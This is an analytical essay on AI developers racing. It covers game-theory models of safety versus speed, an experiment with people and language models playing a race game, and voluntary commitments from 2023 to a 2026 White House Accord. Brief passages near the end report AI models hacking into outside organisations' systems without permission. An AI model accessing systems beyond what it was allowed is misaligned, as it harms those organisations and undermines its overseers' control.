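Suppose no team knows its own capability or any other team's. If one of n teams cuts its safety level, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also raises the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which are one in n. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five.

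A legal minimum would work very well in this model. Suppose each of five teams would choose a safety level of 0.2, and a law requires 0.8. Each team would still like to cut its precautions, so they all settle at exactly 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 percent to 20 percent. Every team gives up the same amount, so the most capable one still wins. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest that teams could agree to move away from the equilibrium when the situation is particularly dangerous.

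They also found that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams and both μ and e set to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 percent to 67 percent if the teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader whose rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. This is a reason to be careful about what a mandate makes public, since reports on how close a developer is to a breakthrough may alarm its rivals, even though reports on its safeguards can reassure them.

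### When regulation helps and when it holds back useful risks

A rule that makes developers safer can still do more harm than good. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied when this happens. In their model, an unsafe team moves s times as fast as a safe one, and a team that is always unsafe has a probability p of losing everything. Simulated teams tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

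The first case is a race that will end soon, with a prize far larger than anything the teams can earn on the way. Two unsafe teams share the prize s times as quickly as two safe ones would, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Safety is therefore better for the teams as a whole if s(1 − p) < 1, or equivalently if p > 1 − 1/s.

Teams may still not become safe, because an unsafe team that competes against a safe one takes the whole prize. If a team is equally likely to face either type, being unsafe brings three times the share of the prize that being safe does, before accounting for s and p. Safety spreads only if 3s(1 − p) is less than 1, so p has to be above 1 − 1/(3s). If unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast (s = 1.5), this cut-off is 0.78, while the other is 0.33.

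| Risk to an unsafe team | Best for the teams overall | What the teams end up doing | Effect of a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 ("innovation zone") | Unsafe | Unsafe | Gives up useful speed |
| 0.33 to 0.78 ("dilemma zone") | Safe | Unsafe | Makes the teams better off |
| Above 0.78 ("compliance zone") | Safe | Safe | None |

With more than two teams, the dilemma zone grows and the compliance zone disappears, because an unsafe team is more likely to win. The case for regulation is therefore stronger when more teams compete.

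If the prize is so far off that teams care more about their income along the way, most teams choose to be safe without any rule. At fairly low levels of risk, they can be more careful than is good for them as a group. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should then encourage risk-taking, for example by monitoring less. A government that wrongly thought the prize was close could do harm by enforcing safety too strictly.

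How far this applies to frontier AI depends on whose welfare counts. Han and colleagues measure social welfare as the average earnings of the teams. They checked that their results for a short race still hold if the teams share the damage from a setback, but this doesn't cover disasters that harm the public. It may be sensible to let a company run a 20 percent risk of losing its investment, but not a 20 percent risk of killing many other people. The innovation zone is therefore a poor argument against rules for catastrophes, though it is a good one against heavy rules for ordinary product failures.

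The value of arriving early also matters. Unsafe development is one and a half times as fast in both models, but mutual safety is better for both developers once p passes 0.132 in the nine-round game above, compared with 0.33 in Han and colleagues' model. The nine-round game lasts equally long whatever the developers do, so nobody gets the prize sooner if both race. In Han and colleagues' model, racing does bring the prize sooner, and this counts as a benefit. People who disagree about whether a rule would prevent useful risks may be disagreeing about how much it is worth to have powerful AI a few years earlier.

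A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), models safe teams that can slow down unsafe ones, for example by reporting their misconduct or refusing to work with them. Punishing also slows the punisher. If the punishment is strong enough to bring an unsafe team to a halt, safe teams gain the advantage throughout the dilemma zone, even when punishing slows them just as much. But punishment that slows the offender a lot and the punisher only a little also reduces risk-taking in the innovation zone, where the teams would have been better off without the punishment.

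Rewards for safe teams don't have this side effect, though they usually do less to stop unsafe development in the dilemma zone. Han and colleagues suggest rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and penalties when it is clearly high. In their model, competitors impose the penalties and give up some of their own speed to do so, so a public enforcer might do better than the competitors in the model.

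### Why a minimum standard may not slow anyone

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can go faster only by cutting its precautions, so a minimum safety standard also limits speed. Real developers can go faster in other ways, such as buying more chips or moving computing power from customers to research. A minimum safety standard allows these and does not reduce the reward for finishing first.

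A legal minimum for safety may also be too low to change anything. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. These firms lose money when the model makes mistakes, such as giving a customer bad legal advice, so they pay for extra safety training. A legal minimum at or below the level they would have chosen has no effect. A higher one increases their spending on safety but reduces their profits, and if it is very strict, they may stop using the model.

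The effect of a safety floor also depends on whom it applies to. Suppose a company gives its model 400 units of safety training, and each firm that adapts it wants a total of 1,000, so the firm adds the other 600. If a law makes the company provide 700, each firm adds only 300 and the total is still 1,000. The law moves some of the cost from the firms to the company, but it doesn't make the product safer unless it requires more than 1,000 units.

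Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes perfect enforcement. It fits mistakes that customers notice, and for these he finds that competition generally leads firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The same should not be expected for rare disasters whose victims are not customers. The point about low floors applies to both kinds of harm. SB 53 wrote into law commitments that several large developers had already made, so its immediate effect on their conduct was likely to be small. Such a floor may become more valuable later if competition would otherwise lead them to abandon those commitments.

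### Which parts of the incentive a common rule can remove

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the pressure to race, which a safety floor leaves unchanged. In its model, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the future profits of all three. The pressure to race is measured by how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the hazard before a developer accepted it. Hazard means the cumulative risk of catastrophe, expressed in a form that can be added up from month to month. A racing developer accepts the delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. If the three could set a common pace to maximise their joint profits, they would accept the delay if it cut the hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points.

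| Part of the incentive | Size (points per month) | Where it comes from | With a common limit on research | With a safety floor only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25 | Profits are worth more if they come sooner | Remains | Remains |
| Hazard externality | 0.50 | Each developer counts only a third of the hazard it adds | Removed | Remains |
| Contest | 7.5 | A head start improves the odds of winning the prize | Removed | Remains |

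A common limit removes the contest because all the developers arrive together, so going faster would not improve anyone's odds of winning. It also removes the externality because the industry as a whole has to take all the hazard into account. The developers are still impatient and still disregard people outside the industry, because the common pace is the one that suits them best. A legislature that considered everyone's losses would presumably choose a slower pace.

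In the model, racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under the best limit that binds every developer, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance falls to 6 percent. That limit is close to a halt, since it leaves only 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research. If the limit can add no more than a year to the 18 months, the chance is still 47 percent. When one developer adopts the near-halt alone, the others cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the near-halt binds everyone.

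A safety floor does less to reduce the risk. If a law makes every developer use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the developers raise their research share from 50 percent to 75, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 54. They speed up because safer development makes speed less dangerous to them. The model probably exaggerates this response, because it leaves out payments from customers and so gives developers no reason to reserve computing power for serving them. But developers also speed up in a milder case, where safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 63 percent at the old pace, but it falls only to 66 because they speed up, which removes roughly a quarter of the benefit.

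The model is better evidence about the direction of these effects than about their size. It takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario, assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and then makes the contest strong enough to produce that spending. The 7.5 therefore reflects whatever discounting and the externality could not explain. The contest's share of the extra risk from racing also depends on the order of removal, at 91 percent if the contest is removed first and 39 percent if the externality is. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 percent instead, these shares fall to 69 and 20 percent. Whatever the numbers, a floor leaves the contest in place because a developer that meets the standard and arrives early still wins.

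A mandatory RSP with a strict pause would fall between a safety floor and a common limit. Suppose two developers each have a model like Heron that reaches a threshold in the same week, and neither has the required security. Both must stop training, so neither can gain on the other by continuing. But whichever finishes its security first may resume first, and developers still benefit from being ahead, so they now race to satisfy the rule. This is an improvement if the only way to satisfy it is to build good safeguards, because competition then rewards safety work. If a developer can satisfy it with a weak argument that its safeguards are adequate, competition will encourage weak arguments, and the pause will end as soon as the developer has written one.

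## When rivals would hold back without a law

Some developers say they would slow down if their rivals did. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that both companies want to go slower if everyone else does. If so, reassuring each developer that the others will slow down may matter more than forcing it to do so.

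*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, finds that whether reassurance is enough depends on how dangerous a race is to the developers themselves.

### A race against a safety threshold

In the model, two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. No disaster can happen while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together.

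Suppose the firms are level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If they pace, both move at speed g and stay on the threshold. Their profits then grow at rate g(α − β) without risk. If they discount future profits at rate r, a stream of profits that starts at 1 a year is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race instead, their profits grow at the faster rate of α − β, but a disaster may end them. Let λ be the hazard, the rate per year at which disaster strikes, and suppose for now that it is constant. It lowers the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate would, so racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if r − g(α − β) is no larger than r − (α − β) + λ, which simplifies to:

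λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

Both firms prefer to pace if the hazard is at least as large as the extra growth in profits they both get by racing. If the hazard rises as capability pulls further ahead of safety, the same condition applies to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

For example, let g be 0.5 and α − β be 0.1. Profits grow by about 10 percent a year if the firms race and 5 percent if they pace, so the cut-off hazard is 0.05 a year, which means a just under 5 percent chance of disaster each year. With a discount rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 10 times current annual profits. Racing is worth 14.3 times if the hazard is 0.02, 10 times if it is 0.05, and 6.7 times if it is 0.10.

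### Racing only, both possible, or pacing only

Two firms that both prefer pacing to racing can still fail to pace if neither can respond to the other. Mutual safety often broke down in the nine-round game for this reason, because each developer chose one course for the whole race. In this model, each firm sees immediately if its rival speeds up and can do the same, so a firm that breaks away gains no lasting lead and starts a race that both consider worse. Pacing can therefore last whenever both firms prefer it to racing, provided they start on the threshold.

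Racing may also persist. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader briefly slows to the threshold speed, it avoids the hazard during that time but gives up growth of (1 − g)α. It would lose less in a joint slowdown, because its rival's slower progress would offset part of the loss. Slowing down alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. This second cut-off is 0.15 if α is 0.3 and β is 0.2.

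| Hazard per year in the example | What can last | What a mandate would add |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing only | Restraint that neither firm wants |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing or pacing | Confidence that the rival will pace |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing only | Little, unless the firms misjudge the risk or are already far above the threshold |

In the first row, a voluntary agreement would fail because each firm would rather race even if it were sure the other would pace. With a hazard of 0.04, the firms still prefer to race even though the chance of a disaster within ten years is 33 percent. They count only their own lost profits, so the case for a mandate again rests on harm to everyone else. If they also cared about that harm, they would be willing to pace at lower levels of hazard.

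A law would work most easily in the middle row, where both firms want to pace and each will do so if it believes the other will. Modest penalties could be enough, and so could a public agreement if the firms can check that everyone complies. But firms left to coordinate by themselves won't necessarily choose the safest arrangement. With the numbers above, both could earn more by taking turns at risky development beyond the threshold than by pacing. A mandate could rule this out.

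"Pacing only" in the last row applies to firms that start near the threshold. Models already above it remain dangerous during a pause, so waiting for safety to catch up is risky. At a constant hazard of 0.20, both firms would rather keep racing than wait if safety needs more than about 5.2 years to catch up. At a hazard of 0.10, the limit is about 3.2 years. A government that acts late may therefore have to order a pause that the firms would have accepted a few years earlier.

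A government could also make the threshold rise faster, such as by paying for safety research. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cut-offs in the example fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, because racing then brings less extra growth. Firms would then pace at risk levels where they would previously have raced.

### Capabilities hidden inside a company

The analysis so far assumes that each firm knows exactly how advanced its rival is. In practice, developers use their newest models internally before they release them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* accounts for this by assuming that a firm's progress becomes visible only after a fixed lag. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival races from then on.

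The lag matters only when the hazard is between the two cut-offs. Below the lower one, the firms won't pace even with no lag, and above the upper one, they can pace however long the lag is. Between them, pacing can last only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers used above, the longest lag at which it can last is nearly six years if the hazard is 0.10, one year if it is 0.06 and six months if it is 0.055. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when firms only slightly prefer pacing to racing.

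This version of the model assumes that a system creates no risk until its developer releases it. That assumption is a poor fit for AI that automates research, where much of the danger comes from internal use. The paper suggests outside evaluators with access to internal models only as a way to shorten the lag, but they could also detect this danger as well as the cheating.

Firms also need to trust each other's intentions. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume a firm that stops cannot restart, and each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops. If trust is low, the race always ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster strikes. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

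Faster detection doesn't always help. Each firm would prefer to stop only after confirming that the other has stopped, and faster detection reduces what a firm loses by waiting. At intermediate levels of trust, a moderate improvement in monitoring can therefore prevent the firms from stopping early, though a large enough improvement makes early stopping possible again. A mandate with a deadline avoids this problem because no firm has to stop first. It also directly improves trust if the enforcer can stop a developer that would never have stopped voluntarily.

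### More than two firms

Both models have two firms, but Fudenberg and Koh note that one of their results extends to any number. If all the firms can see each other, a firm that stops at the right moment knows that the others will see it and stop in turn, until the last one has no reason to continue. This requires every firm to be rational and visible, which is a stronger assumption for six developers than for two.

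*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about larger groups. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing developers, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. As the number grows, each developer bears a smaller share of the hazard it creates and has more rivals to take the prize from. A voluntary pledge to keep to the best common pace would not hold in this model, because each developer would gain by speeding up again.

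The two models differ on pledges mostly because they make different assumptions about timing. In one, developers choose a single level of research for the whole period, so nobody can respond to a broken pledge by speeding up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they can respond immediately. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they respond to one another but often learn late what the others have done.

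### "I will if you will"

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back if others do too. It protects a developer from the main risk of restraint, that a less careful rival takes the lead. So it suits the middle range of hazard, where developers want to hold back but are afraid to do it alone. It is useless in the racing-only range, where no developer wants the condition to be met.

Whether a conditional promise leads to a pause can depend on its wording. If two developers each promise to pause once they have confirmed that the other has paused, both can keep the promise forever without pausing. It would be better for the promise to take effect for all developers on the same day, after the last one has signed, so that signing binds no one unless the others sign too. However, any developer whose signature is required can block the agreement, and a developer left out of it can take advantage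 of those who sign.

A promise like this also needs a penalty for breaking it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied one such penalty in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, using the short race with innovation, dilemma and compliance zones. Before the race, each of two teams decides whether to pledge to be safe, and the pledge counts only if both make it. If a team then breaks its pledge, the other team or an outside institution can slow it down. A team that refuses to pledge can take risks openly without punishment.

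When the risk is low in the simulations, teams that refuse to pledge and openly take risks become the most common, which is the best result for the teams overall. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, the most successful teams pledge, keep their word and punish those that don't. If they meet a team that won't pledge, they take risks too, so that team can't gain an advantage by refusing. At still higher risks, most teams act safely without a pledge.

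The pledge scheme does better than punishing all risk-taking in two situations. The first is when the risk is low and punishment slows the offender a lot but the punisher only a little. The pledge scheme then allows useful risks that punishing all risk-taking would deter, which helps if a regulator can't tell how large the risk is. The second is when punishment slows the punisher as much as the offender. Punishing all risk-taking then leaves a lot of unsafe development in the lower part of the dilemma zone, for instance when the risk is 60 percent, and pledges reduce it. At risks of 75 or 90 percent, most teams develop safely under either approach.

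The second advantage of pledges shrinks if a public body punishes unsafe teams, since it isn't in the race and has no speed to lose. One penalty that Han and colleagues tried cuts an unsafe team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, below a safe team's speed. If every unsafe team faced that penalty, taking risks should no longer be worthwhile anywhere in the dilemma zone, even without pledges. The remaining advantage of pledges would be that they don't discourage useful risk-taking.

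As in this group's earlier models, though, only the teams' own earnings count, so this advantage does not carry over to catastrophic risks. When outsiders would also be harmed, the developer that refuses to pledge is the one that most needs a rule, and this scheme deliberately exempts it. With two teams, the threat to take risks in return discourages either from refusing, but in an industry of six, one refusal might lead the other five to race. The study did not examine pledges among more than two teams.

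Studies of other cooperation games give some support for pledges. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, reports that prior agreements produced more cooperation than punishment without an agreement. Agreements worked if arranging them cost little compared with the benefits of cooperating, and if those who broke them had to pay enough compensation to drive out people who signed in bad faith.

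### How people behave in a race

The players in these models either calculate their best strategy or copy successful ones. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in the nine-round game described earlier. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Each participant played against a stranger. In each round, both players chose at the same time and then saw each other's choice, progress and accumulated risk. The prize was worth £2.

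The maximum risk of losing everything (p in the earlier calculations) was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants who won or tied after being unsafe in half the rounds faced half that risk, and those who lost the race faced none.

Participants chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time, whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Their willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, barely predicted their choices. Both results contradicted the main predictions the researchers had registered in advance, which were that people would choose more safely at the higher risk and that willingness to gamble would predict unsafe choices.

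The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first participants behaved. Its members were unsafe 64 percent of the time. This difference was statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics. About 69 percent of the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

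The earlier calculations make the lack of a difference between 60 and 90 percent less surprising. If each player keeps to one course, the best choice at both figures depends on what the rival will do. That fits the clearest pattern in the data, which is that the odds of a participant being unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. The researchers found this pattern only by exploring the results after their predictions had failed.

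The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a participant was ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis controlled for the participant's first choice. When the participant had just been unsafe and the rival safe, a larger lead was, if anything, associated with slightly more unsafe choices.

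The game's rules may also explain part of the pattern. Losers faced no risk, so a participant who expected to lose could earn more in each round by being unsafe. Outside the game, a developer in second place can still cause a disaster.

### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the game with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the models differed from one another far more than the human groups had.

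| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

People and models played differently in ways the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was low and in almost none when it was high, whereas the maximum risk seemed to make little difference to people. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on its position in the race. Individual people also varied much more than repeated runs of most models did.

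Risk-taking did not consistently rise with the number of rivals. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. This is only weak evidence against the prediction that larger groups race harder, because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

Small changes to the instructions could affect the models' choices more than the game did. Some prompts described how the executive in charge of the company felt about risk. Changing that description from the most cautious to the boldest raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Pham and colleagues also checked whether a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of those about updating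 the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. A model can therefore make plausible choices without following the race. These results are a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for company boards when testing a policy.

### From players to companies

The human experiment makes it more plausible that developers copy each other's risk-taking, because people did so even for small sums and against strangers. It doesn't show how strongly a company would react, because a board has months to decide, can consult lawyers and has far more than £2 at stake. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it doesn't measure how much unsafe behaviour competition caused.

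The results are more worrying because participants in the game had much better information about their rival than developers have about each other. They saw every choice their rival made as soon as the round ended. In the models above, this kind of visibility allows rivals to hold back without a law, yet participants were still unsafe more than half the time. But they couldn't talk to each other or make promises, and the race could end at any point after the fifth round, so they had little chance to build trust.

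The pairs in this experiment could not sign a pledge and were not fined for unsafe choices, so it does not compare the two remedies directly. The more useful evidence about pledges comes from what developers have done after making them.

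## How voluntary agreements among developers have worked

Leading AI developers have made three sets of joint safety promises since 2023, two at the White House and one at an international summit in Seoul. None carried penalties, and all left the companies a lot of freedom to decide what counted as compliance.

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. They would have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find flaws before release (red-teaming), share information about risks with one another and with governments, protect unreleased model weights, and encourage outsiders to report vulnerabilities. They would also label AI-generated audio and images, publish what their models could and couldn't do, study harms to society, and build AI to help with problems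 such as disease and climate change. Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

The promises about particular models covered only generative models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other best models then available. The companies intended to keep their promises until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Most of the promises were about procedure. Companies promised to red-team their models, for example, but not to hold a model back if the testers found something alarming. The White House appointed nobody to check whether the companies complied.

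Within a week of their voluntary commitments, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. It is hard to say how much of this the companies would have done anyway.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on this commitment, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent.

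A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Companies have some reason not to describe their security in detail, since doing so could help a thief. But rivals can't see private compliance either, so developers who would protect their models only if others did the same learned almost nothing from this promise about whether the others were doing so. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a way outsiders can verify.

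A developer can score highly and publish a great deal about its testing, yet still ignore what its own staff tell it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that executives at OpenAI, the company with the best score, dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems in 2026.

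### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Sixteen developers went further in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which they made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to explain how it would keep the risks below them. If it couldn't keep them below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each also agreed to publish a framework containing all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

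On paper, the agreement was a joint promise to follow an RSP with a strict pause. The signatories included companies from China, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. But each company chose its own thresholds, and no common inspector was responsible for reading the frameworks or checking whether the companies followed them.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025. Two of them, Magic and Nvidia, had signed up after the summit, so only ten of the original 16 had kept the promise to publish, which is the easiest part of the agreement to verify. xAI met the Paris deadline with a draft that applied only to models it was not yet developing. It promised a revised version within three months but did not publish one until August 2025.

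*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52 percent, so companies could have improved a lot without inventing new practices.

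These scores compare the companies' written frameworks with a demanding ideal that the companies never promised to meet, and they don't measure conduct. A score of 35 percent therefore doesn't mean that a company broke 65 percent of its commitments. Two of the gaps are more damaging because they concern the central promise and let a company truthfully say it has never crossed its own limits. Almost none of the companies had put a number on how much risk they would tolerate, and they generally hadn't specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

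Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model some weeks later. In August, according to TIME, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them. The dispute ended there because no body had the authority to decide who was right. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. This was a much larger retreat from what the Seoul text describes, and it also had no formal consequence under the agreement.

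The Seoul commitments probably got more companies to write frameworks, since several published theirs just before the Paris deadline. They seem to have had much less effect on whether companies hold back a finished model, which is the decision that matters for racing.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

By the summer of 2026, the Trump administration was also using voluntary arrangements. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, a White House meeting in early August between officials and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others produced a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. The government did not publish the rules, which made smaller AI developers unhappy. Such secrecy makes an agreement less effective against racing, because developers left out of the talks can't tell what their rivals have accepted.

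President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on his social network as one page of text and one of signatures. He signed it on 29 September 2026 along with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text, including the "four layers of controls and audits" that each company must set up.

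| Layer | What the company must do | What the text leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models don't hack into systems | How dangerous a model may be, and what to do if it is too dangerous |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work as intended and that somebody fixes any problems | The team's size and powers |
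| Outside auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work as intended | Which auditor to hire, and how much access to give it |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive reports from all these teams and make sure that the company fixes problems | Whether to publish anything |

The outside auditor is the main advance on the 2023 promises, but it judges only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. A developer with weak controls that run as designed would pass. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, criticizes the pact more generally for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

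None of the four layers contains a capability threshold or a duty to delay a model. In this respect the Accord commits signatories to less than the Seoul commitments did two years earlier. It is unclear how rivals would learn whether a signatory was complying, because the auditors' reports go to the company's own board. The Accord promises that the controls will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but both groups may have to rely on the company's own account of its compliance.

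The Accord has no enforcer. Before its release, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, according to *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026). The published text states none, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026), and Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The omission is notable because the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise might count as deception. This is the closest existing legal penalty for breaking the Accord, though it would punish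 the false statement, not the unsafe conduct.

The text allows only that writing these steps into law might be sensible at some later point. The companies say they will take the steps whether or not the law requires it. They also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

Two of the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg, called the Accord a start. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI and did not sign, treated it as already a success and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". Even Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing down, said after the meeting that the companies needed to work together to "win safely".

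The Accord has some substance. Its wording on hacking addresses problems that developers had already reported. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed testing incidents. An internal team with the power to get problems fixed, and a board committee that hears about them, might have made the warnings at OpenAI harder to ignore. These measures could make each advance in capability safer, but they give developers no reason to advance more slowly.

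Two months is too short to judge compliance. The most striking act of restraint since then, Anthropic's unilateral pause on new releases, went beyond anything in the four layers, so it isn't evidence that the Accord works.

### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

The AI agreements are recent, but researchers have had time to study an older one in the chemical industry. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry lost public trust, including companies that had nothing to do with the leak. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of principles and management codes that its members had to adopt. In its early years, the programme had no outside audits and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

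King and Lenox (2000) tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, worked in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to a public register to compare members' plants with non-members' from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for plant size, type of business and the toxicity of each chemical. Members started out dirtier than comparable companies, and after the programme began they improved more slowly than non-members.

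Their explanation is that poor performers had the most to gain from the programme's reputation and could join without changing much. If membership signals responsibility and requires little change, it attracts the companies that most need to look responsible, so the problem is which companies join as well as how little effort they make.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later tried to account for companies choosing whether to join, and found that membership raised plants' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But when they studied industrial accidents, they found that membership made accidents roughly 70 percent less likely. One possible reason is that a serious accident is visible and expensive for the company, while a little extra pollution is neither. Self-regulation may work better where it already serves a company's own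 interests.

That gives some hope for AI, where companies also want to avoid a public disaster. The parallel with Bhopal is fairly close, since the Accord also followed a series of accidents that embarrassed an entire industry. Six companies can monitor one another more easily than the many members of a chemical association could.

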